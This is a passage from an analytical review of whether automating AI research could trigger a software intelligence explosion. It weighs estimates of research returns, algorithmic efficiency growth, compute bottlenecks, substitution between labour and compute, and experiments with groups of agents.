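*Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) challenged the finding. If a database has no reference list for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 once it is cited. Such gaps are more common in older records. If 25 per cent of papers from one decade and 5 per cent from a later decade lacked recorded references, and all other papers averaged 0.05 in both decades, the overall average would fall from 0.29 to 0.10 without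 any change in science.

Holst and his co-authors argued that this accounts for the reported decline. A plotting error had left these perfect scores out of the original charts, although they remained in the averages. The critics looked up a sample of the original documents and found that most did contain references. They also showed that the decline still appears if one shuffles the citations at random but leaves the gaps in place.

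Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 with *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They reported that a statistically significant decline remains in their critics' preferred data after excluding every work without references, and that the critics' regression shows one too. They also objected that those data contain nearly three times as many papers without references as their own dataset does.

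The reply makes it likely that some decline is real, but it doesn't support the original figures of over 90 per cent. With so many papers, even a small change is statistically significant. Reference lists have also grown longer, so later authors are more likely to cite something on them, which lowers the index for reasons unrelated to originality.

Even a perfectly measured index would be a poor measure of how useful research is. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons scores below zero because it built on earlier theorems that people kept citing, yet chemists and physicists use the method every day. A new way of training language models could halve the cost of training and still score near zero if researchers who cite it also cite the older methods it improves.

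### Scientists' own judgement

Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen surveyed 93 physicists from leading departments for *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, published in The Atlantic in 2018. They showed the physicists pairs of discoveries that had won the Nobel Prize and asked which was more important. From the 1,370 comparisons, they calculated how often physicists would rate a discovery from one decade above one from another.

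Physics had a golden age from the 1910s to the 1930s, when researchers developed quantum mechanics, and a survey rated discoveries from later decades lower. Similar surveys in chemistry and medicine showed a slight improvement after the middle of the century. Collison and Nielsen concluded that the best discoveries had become at most slightly more important, although the world was spending vastly more on science.

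The comparison ends with the 1980s because few later discoveries had won a Nobel Prize when the survey was done. Older discoveries have also had longer to prove their importance and enter the textbooks. And since each field gets one prize a year, the survey measures how good the best discoveries were, not how many excellent ones there were. It also leaves out computer science, which has no Nobel Prize of its own. Still, if far more scientists were each as likely as before to make a great discovery, we would expect the best discovery of a typical year to be better than it used to be, but in physics the judges thought it was worse.

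### What counts as an idea

The studies seem to contradict one another partly because they count different things.

| Study | What counts as an idea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | A fixed percentage gain in output | Much harder to find |
| Fort and colleagues | A patent, sometimes weighted by citations or novelty | No harder to find |
| Ando and colleagues | A gain in a factory's productivity | Research more effective, but out of date sooner |
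| Park, Leahey and Funk | A paper or patent that displaces earlier work | Rarer on average, similar in number; size of decline disputed |
| Collison and Nielsen | A Nobel-winning discovery, as other scientists rank it | Less important in physics, slightly more in chemistry and medicine |

The evidence conflicts most on patents. The Census study finds that firms get more patents per dollar, including more breakthroughs, while the average patent appears less disruptive on the CD index. Both can be true if firms produce a growing number of useful patents that build on existing technology.

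Only some of these results bear on r, the return to research. The factory elasticities of 0.01 to 0.02 come from comparing firms in the same industry and year. They leave out everything the whole industry learns from its combined research, so they are not estimates of r.

Patents per research dollar are more informative. In Jones's equation with λ set to 1, new ideas per unit of effort are proportional to A^(1 − β). If every patent counts as one idea and A is the stock of patents, a 1.5-fold rise in patents per dollar means that β is below 1 and r is above 1. For example, if the stock of patents had tripled over the period, β would be about 0.63 and r about 1.6. The count of disruptive works instead implies that β is above 1 and r is below 1, because the number each year stayed constant while the research workforce grew, so output per researcher fell.

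These values of r describe the number of patents or disruptive papers, and would apply to technology itself only if technology grew in proportion. If productivity doubled only once for every three doublings of the patent stock, an r of 1.6 for patents would mean an r of about 0.5 for productivity, close to the 0.3 calculated for the American economy. The two sides can therefore accept the same data and still disagree about why so many patents yield so little growth. The 0.3 figure is a fair estimate of the return to research if patents have become less useful, but it is too low if the economy makes poorer use of good inventions. In that case, it would be especially misleading for an AI company that uses its own inventions immediately.

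The Census results make the second explanation more plausible, but they don't establish a value of r for AI. That value depends on how much each new method improves algorithmic efficiency, which patent counts and citations don't measure.

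## Estimates of returns to research in software and AI

Algorithmic efficiency measures progress in AI software more directly than patents or citations do. To estimate r, we divide the continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the continuous growth rate of research effort. A quantity that triples every year has a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1 per year. Researchers outside the AI companies have to infer both rates from scattered public data, and their figures differ so much that estimates of r range from well below 1 to well above it.

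### How fast algorithms improve

Most studies fix a level of performance and track how much computing power later systems need to reach it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects the older results. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Rougher data over shorter periods gave halving times of 4 to 6 months for translation, 4 months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) later estimated a halving time of 9 months for image recognition.

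For language models, most later work relies on *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. The data cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, so they exclude gains from fine-tuning and from the software that lets a model use tools.

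Estimates for the whole process are higher. Cunningham and colleagues list one of 3.5-fold a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) and one of tenfold a year from Ho's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026). They warn that estimates of the computing power used for models since 2024 are uncertain, so the most recent progress is the hardest to measure.

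Those figures concern training, but the cost of running a finished model determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its computers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science with models that anyone can download. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that this cost fell about 3.2-fold a year. Unadjusted prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, partly because of better chips, changes in pricing, and companies spending more on training to make models cheaper to run.

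*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the lowest estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on training at large scale.

| Study | Published | What improved | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2020 | Training, image recognition | 1.7-fold | not given |
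| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2022 | Training, image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2024 | Pretraining, language models | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 2025 | Whole process | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | 2025 | Running a model | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 2025 | Training, gains that work at any scale | 1.1-fold | not given |
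| Ho | 2026 | Whole process | 10-fold | not given |

The estimates vary this much partly because studies measure different things, but the range from a single study can be just as wide. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's data are compatible with anything from a doubling each year to a 37-fold gain.

### How fast research effort grows

Staff numbers are the easiest measure of effort to get. Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, though that includes people who do no research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a rate of about 2.4-fold, but notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year. Hiring a researcher from a university or a smaller firm increases OpenAI's headcount without increasing the world's supply of researchers.

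Research effort includes computing power for experiments as well as staff. Tadepalli cites a calculation in which experiments account for two thirds of research spending and grow 3.7-fold a year, while staff account for the remaining third and grow 2.3-fold. Combined, research effort grows about 3.2-fold a year.

These choices can move r from well above 1 to below 1. Dividing the 2.7-fold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency by the growth of staff across the sector gives an r of 4.8. Dividing it by the growth of staff at the leading companies gives 1.15, and also counting experimental compute as an input lowers r to 0.86.

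There are good reasons to doubt each of these. Leading companies use ideas that universities and rivals publish, so the research behind their progress has probably grown more slowly than their own staff, and 1.15 may be too low. But dividing by staff alone ignores the contribution of extra computers, so it overstates the labour-only r that Chan and colleagues want. The periods also differ, because the efficiency figure covers 2012 to 2023, whereas the staff figures begin around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If effort grew more slowly in the earlier years, this calculation understates r for those years.

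### Estimates from particular fields

Studying a narrower field, where the same people do most of the relevant research, avoids some of these problems. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho did this in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For computer vision, they measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Ho and Whitfill made newer estimates, including one for language models, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025).

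| Field | Estimate by | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.1 | not given |
| Computer vision | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.6 | not given |
| Boolean satisfiability | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 3.5 | not given |
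| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

(Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Boolean satisfiability programs search for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true.)

Most of the central estimates for software are above 1, unlike those for crops and the economy as a whole. But the ranges for chess and computer vision include 1. The whole range for language models is above 1, though that estimate depends on the uncertain growth rates discussed earlier. All these figures describe research by people, who had more computing power every year.

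Returns to research might be higher still for software in general, but the evidence is thin. Forethought compares the median rate of improvement across many families of algorithms, 28 per cent a year on large problems, with growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer-science degrees. That gives an r of 4. However, few programmers design new algorithms, and Eth and Davidson advise treating the estimate with particular caution. Rates of improvement also varied widely, with nearly half of the families hardly improving at all and about a quarter doubling their efficiency in less than a year.

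### Adjusting for what efficiency leaves out

Forethought's report starts from the efficiency estimates and makes three adjustments. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from better fine-tuning, better tools and faster ways of running models, which Eth and Davidson think could raise r by up to a factor of two. They add perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities. An improvement that lets a model do something new may not reduce the compute needed for tasks it could already do, so efficiency studies miss it. They count such an improvement as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's intellectual output as doubling efficiency would.

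With both adjustments, their best guess for r is about 1 to 4. They then reduce it to about 0.5 to 2, because computing power was growing during past progress and researchers with fixed hardware would probably find fewer improvements. They give no central estimate, but the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1.

It is reasonable to adjust the estimates upward, because a study of training compute would miss most of an improvement like ChatGPT, which was far more useful than its underlying model. But the sizes of the upward adjustments are guesses, and so is the size of the reduction for fixed hardware. If the true adjustments were 1.3 and 1.3 instead of 2 and 2, an efficiency-based r of 1.2 would rise to about 2 instead of 4.8, and halving it for fixed hardware would bring it back to about the threshold.

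Eth and Davidson also point out that r must eventually fall to zero, when nobody can get any more out of a given computer. They see no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability, because humans are merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. On this view, an explosion is more likely if AI automates research soon, while many improvements remain.

### How strong the feedback is now

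An explosion also depends on how much research effort a better algorithm adds, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate through the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their three-term condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes:

r × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of growth in efficiency) > 1

For r, they assume that efficiency triples every year, rounding the 2024 estimate for language models up slightly. Staff and computing power for experiments have each grown about threefold a year too, so they take effort to have tripled as well. This gives:

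r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

The last term is 6.5, the same slope that gives about 15 ECI points for a tenfold increase in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a better algorithm helps as much as an equivalent increase in compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they solve for the value that would bring the product to 1:

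1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

Each ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

To see how close AI is to this, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points more. They assume that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start of the period, since the evidence from that time was mixed, and a fourfold speed-up at the end, because Anthropic's engineers reported one in a survey. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point:

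4^(1/16) = 1.09

In continuous terms, that is 0.087 per point, and the three terms multiply to 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. A doubling of efficiency would then add about 48 per cent to research effort. Since r is 1, the next doubling would need twice as much work as the last and take about 35 per cent longer. For the product to reach the threshold, engineers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over the period instead of four times.

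The fourfold speed-up is by far the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate, because engineers judged their own productivity. The survey also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may be the wrong number to divide by. Speeding up people's work also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research needs computing power too. If staff account for a third of research effort, in line with an older estimate of their share of training costs, a fourfold speed-up in their work would raise research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.6. That is only about 3 per cent per ECI point.

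Averaging over the whole period, however, could understate the recent gain per point. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced all of the fourfold speed-up, the recent gain would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But counting staff as a third of research effort would reduce the 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

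The assumption about r matters nearly as much. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, while effort still tripled, r would be 2.1. Each point would need to add about 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent estimate would be enough for acceleration. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year instead, each point would need to add 18 per cent. Effort may be growing much faster than it was. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has sped up, combining a recent figure for efficiency with an old one for effort would overstate r.

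### Naam's larger shortfall

Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model but finds a shortfall of 5 to 10 times, whereas on their figures feedback 1.8 times stronger would be enough. If r and the 6.5 stay the same, a gap as large as Naam's means in their model that each ECI point currently adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort.

That range is plausible. If staff make up a third of research effort, a fourfold speed-up implies a shortfall of about 5 times, and a twofold speed-up implies a shortfall of about 11 times. A twofold speed-up is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

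Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the effect, which doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. It starts with how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the existing one. Older data imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers of the same quality. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers.

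If that share were 10 per cent, an extra point would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. No company publishes the share, but it would have to be between 29 and 58 per cent to justify the 9 per cent estimate. That seems too high for most of the period since early 2025, when people and experiments still dominated the budget, so Naam's estimate is probably closer than the 9 per cent figure to the average strength of the feedback over that period.

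### Capability and efficiency as separate requirements

Tadepalli uses almost the same r but gets a result more favourable to an explosion. He objects to models in which enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a brilliant researcher, since no number of first-year students could replace the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, research consists of many tasks. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work AI does on them with a given amount of computing power.

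Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for progress to accelerate in the long run. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress, as in the task model of Aghion and his co-authors. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

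He calculates efficiency growth by combining four estimates from the first table, giving half the weight to the cost of running models and a sixth each to pretraining, image recognition and the gains that work at any scale. This gives growth of 0.92 a year in continuous terms, or about 2.5-fold. Dividing by staff growth of 0.86 gives a return of 1.07. If we drop the gains that work at any scale and keep the other weights in proportion, the return rises to 1.26. If we instead count experiments as research effort, it falls to 0.80. So a defensible change to either growth rate can move the return below the threshold or well above it.

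Capability is harder to measure because nobody outside AI companies has a list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, assuming a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. If people were doing 10 per cent of the work today, a year of software progress at this rate would leave them with about 3 per cent.

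How much this helps again depends on how well extra work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. Tadepalli allows for some substitution, so halving the human part of research raises the maximum speed of research nearly sixfold instead of doubling it. His estimated return for capability is 3.45, far above the threshold, and it would still be about 1.35 with no substitution.

However, the 60 per cent estimate comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Choosing a research direction or completing a project can take months, and METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. If long or messy tasks make up more of AI research than this sample suggests, the last tasks left to humans will take longer to automate.

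Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range of plausible values. In 49 per cent, both returns exceeded 1, producing an explosion. In 37 per cent, only capability improved fast enough, in 7 per cent only efficiency did, and in 7 per cent neither did. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

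His model omits experimental compute and AI with better research judgement than any person. Including the first could lower the result, and including the second could raise it. The model also omits the generation time that Ord stresses, so an explosion in it always leads to infinity in finite time.

### Where the estimates part company

Cunningham and colleagues, Tadepalli and Forethought all estimate that r is near 1. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because all three use the same 2024 study of language models and measure effort largely by counting people. If that study is wrong by a factor of two, or headcount is a poor measure of effort, all three estimates will be wrong.

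These estimates lead to different conclusions mainly because they describe different stages of automation. Cunningham et al. and Naam ask how strong the feedback has been while people still did much of the research. Forethought considers the period after AI has taken over all of the research, and assumes that doubling efficiency then doubles research effort. Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run if AI keeps taking over tasks at the recent pace. Feedback could therefore be too weak to sustain acceleration in 2026 and still become strong enough for an explosion later.

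We can use the spending-share method to see how the first stage might lead to the second. Suppose r is 1. If an extra ECI point is worth 30 per cent more AI researchers, the feedback sustains itself once about half of research spending goes on running AI researchers. If a point is worth only 15 per cent more, the product is still just below 1 when all research spending goes on running them. At that level of spending, the product is between about 1 and 2, depending on which figure is right. Forethought's assumption that efficiency and effort double together is at the cautious end of that range.

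This calculation treats r as constant and assumes that companies can keep moving money from people and experiments to AI researchers without running short of people or experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu treat easy substitution between computing power and labour as a separate condition for an explosion. That condition is hard to meet for a company like OpenAI, which used about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other training that never went directly into a product.

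## Computing power, data and parallel work as limits

AI companies have had more researchers and more computers every year. Estimates of r reflect the combined effect of both, but in an explosion driven by software alone, only the supply of researchers would grow. If research also needs computing power, data or time that extra researchers can't replace, even a high r may not be enough to sustain the explosion.

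### Ten times the researchers on the same computers

Suppose a laboratory suddenly has ten times as many researchers but no more compute for experiments. If labour can easily substitute for compute, the researchers can make up for the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully and catching mistakes before a run starts. If it can't, the laboratory will have ten times as many ideas but will have to wait for computers to test most of them.

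Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Here, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how many times research effort multiplies when only the number of researchers grows. It uses the standard formula and assumes that labour and compute initially contribute equally to research.

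| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is 0.5, research effort can never more than double, even with a billion researchers.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu show how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth accelerates only if improvements get easier to find as technology advances. They find that fairly implausible, because a fixed human staff could then cause an explosion too.

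Even the middle case makes an intelligence explosion look less likely. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort at AI companies and labour for the other third. Multiplying by labour's third lowers their central r for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and even the top of their range falls from 3.21 to 1.07. They base the two thirds on compute's share of research spending, which measures its contribution only if companies divide their money efficiently between computers and people. A company that can't hire enough good researchers, or that buys computers early because it expects a shortage, will spend more on compute than compute's contribution justifies.

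### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly records up to 2024 of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using four times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2. If it uses only 41 per cent more, σ is 0.5.

Two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. With raw compute as the second input, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute were strong substitutes. With the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models as the second input, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

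Both results come from the same history, in which wages made up a shrinking share of research costs. The first calculation uses the price of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. On this calculation, companies shifted their spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, as firms do when inputs are substitutes. The second uses the price of a single experiment near the size of the largest models, which grew so fast that this price rose faster than wages. Companies therefore spent a growing share of their money on the input that was getting more expensive, as firms do when an input is essential.

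The data are too weak to decide between the two. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption accounts for much of the second result. It holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant while their price rises sharply, which makes companies look unable to substitute. If companies ran fewer such experiments as the price rose, σ is higher than −0.10.

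The first result is also fragile. It drops to 1.49, with a wide margin of error, when the data start in 2020, and a different way of calculating the price of compute lowers it to 0.89, below the threshold. Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, but the adjustment changed it completely. The second version could also be wrong, and neither version covers a laboratory with millions of AI researchers, where substitution might be much harder than with a few thousand people.

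### Small experiments and large-scale improvements

A common reply is that researchers can test ideas on small models. According to Fortune (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects a swarm of agents to tune small models together and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger scales, with people contributing "on the edges". In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, listed limited experimental compute among several plausible bottlenecks, but thought none of them would be enough to slow an explosion decisively.

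If experiments a thousandth of the size are just as informative, the same computers can run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed saving like this makes research faster without changing whether it accelerates. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

They would also have to avoid discarding ideas that work only at large scale. In the retraining experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, such ideas accounted for most of the past gains in training efficiency. In models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), all the tested innovations together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations the team couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76. The usual estimate of the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is a factor of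 22,000.

Gundlach and his co-authors attribute most of the gap to improvements whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. The largest is the change from LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, to transformers. The transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolate that it was about 77-fold for 2017 training budgets and, even without later refinements, 352-fold for 2023 budgets. The second is a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text, which hardly matters for small models but cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. In the revised version of their study, these two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of a total gain of 3,360-fold. The total was 6,930-fold in the earlier version.

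Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from growth in computing power. Gundlach and his co-authors illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design, in which only part of the model works on each word. The series becomes 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but stays exactly twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. If compute stopped growing, the 63 per cent annual gain would stop too, even though researchers would know as much as before.

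A laboratory with a fixed stock of computers could still improve its software. If everyone had still been using LSTMs in 2023, the discovery of the transformer would have brought the whole 352-fold gain without any extra chips. When compute is fixed, the gains from old discoveries stop growing, but a new discovery still brings whatever gain it offers at the laboratory's existing scale. An explosion on fixed computers would therefore need a steady supply of discoveries like the transformer, and there have been very few.

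Finding these innovations may also take a lot of compute. Gundlach and his co-authors warn that an important innovation can look modest in a small test, and that some might make small models worse. Their experiments suggest a way round this. They detected the transformer's growing advantage by training small models of several sizes and comparing how quickly each design improved, although hindsight made this easier. The extrapolation is also long and sensitive to exactly how LSTMs improve with scale, which few people have studied. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One estimate equates the move to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in training compute.

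More recent evidence from inside Anthropic gives some support to the idea of an explosion, but it is incomplete. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated how much AI speeds up research at the company and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report. The company also keeps buying chips, so its experience is a poor test of what would happen if compute stopped growing.

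### How many researchers can work at once

Unlimited compute would not remove every delay. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers how much work can usefully be done at the same time. In Jones's equation, doubling the researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a hundred of them or a trillion. This implies that enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in ten minutes, which Trammell finds implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity that quickly, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat.

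Trammell identifies two obstacles in AI research. First, training runs and experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each one. Second, a company could not avoid the wait by trying everything at once. Trammell calculates that just storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion parameters would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

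The other obstacle is coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Trammell calls anything that helps with this *parallelization technology*. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a possible example from Harvard's Kempner Institute, a system in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to their contributions, and gradually specialise.

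In Trammell's model, either the supply of researchers or the technology for using them in parallel limits research, whichever is scarcer. Suppose that each doubling of a technology makes the next one take twice as much work, but also makes 2.3 times as many AI researchers available. If all of them can work at once, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. Now suppose there are already more researchers than the laboratory can use. If the number it can use rises 2.15-fold with each doubling, progress accelerates more slowly, with each doubling taking 7 per cent less time than the last. If the number only doubles, every doubling of the technology takes the same time, so progress is exponential. If the number rises by less than that, each doubling of the technology takes longer than the last.

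This weakens the usual inference from historical growth rates. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, Trammell's model rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, just as the simple model does. But if they have improved faster, whether an explosion would follow also depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. History offers little evidence on that if, as Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. An r of 1.5, for example, would imply an explosion in the simple model but would leave the question open in Trammell's.

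Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Because AI researchers can copy knowledge instead of learning it, the switch from people to AI could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. AI researchers may also become more intelligent, which helps even when adding more of them doesn't. Faster thinking would help too, up to a point. If a research cycle consists of five days of thinking and programming followed by a five-day training run, agents that work a hundred times faster cut it from ten days to just over five. Further savings have to come from shorter or fewer training runs.

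### Experiments with groups of agents

OpenAI reported solving a Millennium Prize problem with a system that ran around 10,000 agents at once. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* suggests that groups of agents may offer a new way of turning compute into better results, "at least up to a point". OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. But someone would have to try the problem again with 1,000 agents to learn what the other 9,000 contributed.

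In October 2026, Naam reviewed the available experiments. He found that adding agents helps solve many problems faster, but that the gains in solving harder problems tend to be logarithmic or weaker. With logarithmic returns, going from 10 agents to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

Returns like that would be far too weak for an explosion. Suppose a group's output is 3 with a thousand agents and rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in their number. After ten doublings of software efficiency, the same computers could run about a million agents, with an output of 6. If each doubling made the next just 10 per cent harder, the eleventh would take about 2.6 times as much work as the first. Output would only have doubled, so progress would slow.

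By contrast, Naam reports that Chan and colleagues assume doubling research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6-fold when the level of software stays the same. Ho and Whitfill think it unrealistic for twice as many researchers to make more than twice the progress. They attribute such results to data too poor to separate the effect of extra researchers from the growing difficulty of research. Errors in estimating these two effects can partly cancel out when calculating r, but this justifies relying on r only if the returns to adding researchers still follow the same pattern when their number grows explosively.

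In another test, described in *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026), Anthropic gave four agents a decision to make. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups from most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was nearly always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, however, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time.

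Researchers connected with NTT Research and Harvard had AI agents try to identify a national flag from the part each could see. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report on the study, gives 16 as the best number of agents. Smaller groups gathered too little evidence, and larger ones split into opposing camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses.

These tests show that adding agents can do harm, but they are poor models of AI research. AI researchers who disagree about a training method can often test it, while agents who disagree about a flag can only keep arguing. The result for Mythos 5 also suggests that better models may remove some of the difficulty. Naam wants more data and expects to revise his conclusions as it arrives.

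His distinction between speed and difficulty also matters less for AI research than for a single hard theorem, because much of the research consists of small, separate improvements that agents can look for in parallel. But these improvements overlap. When Gundlach and his co-authors multiplied the savings from individual innovations, they got a 21.7-fold saving, but the innovations together produced only a 7.9-fold saving. A thousand agents that each improve a different part of a training method could therefore report far more progress than the finished system shows. Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. Much of the extra AI work evidently went into something other than running more experiments.

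### Data that researchers have to create

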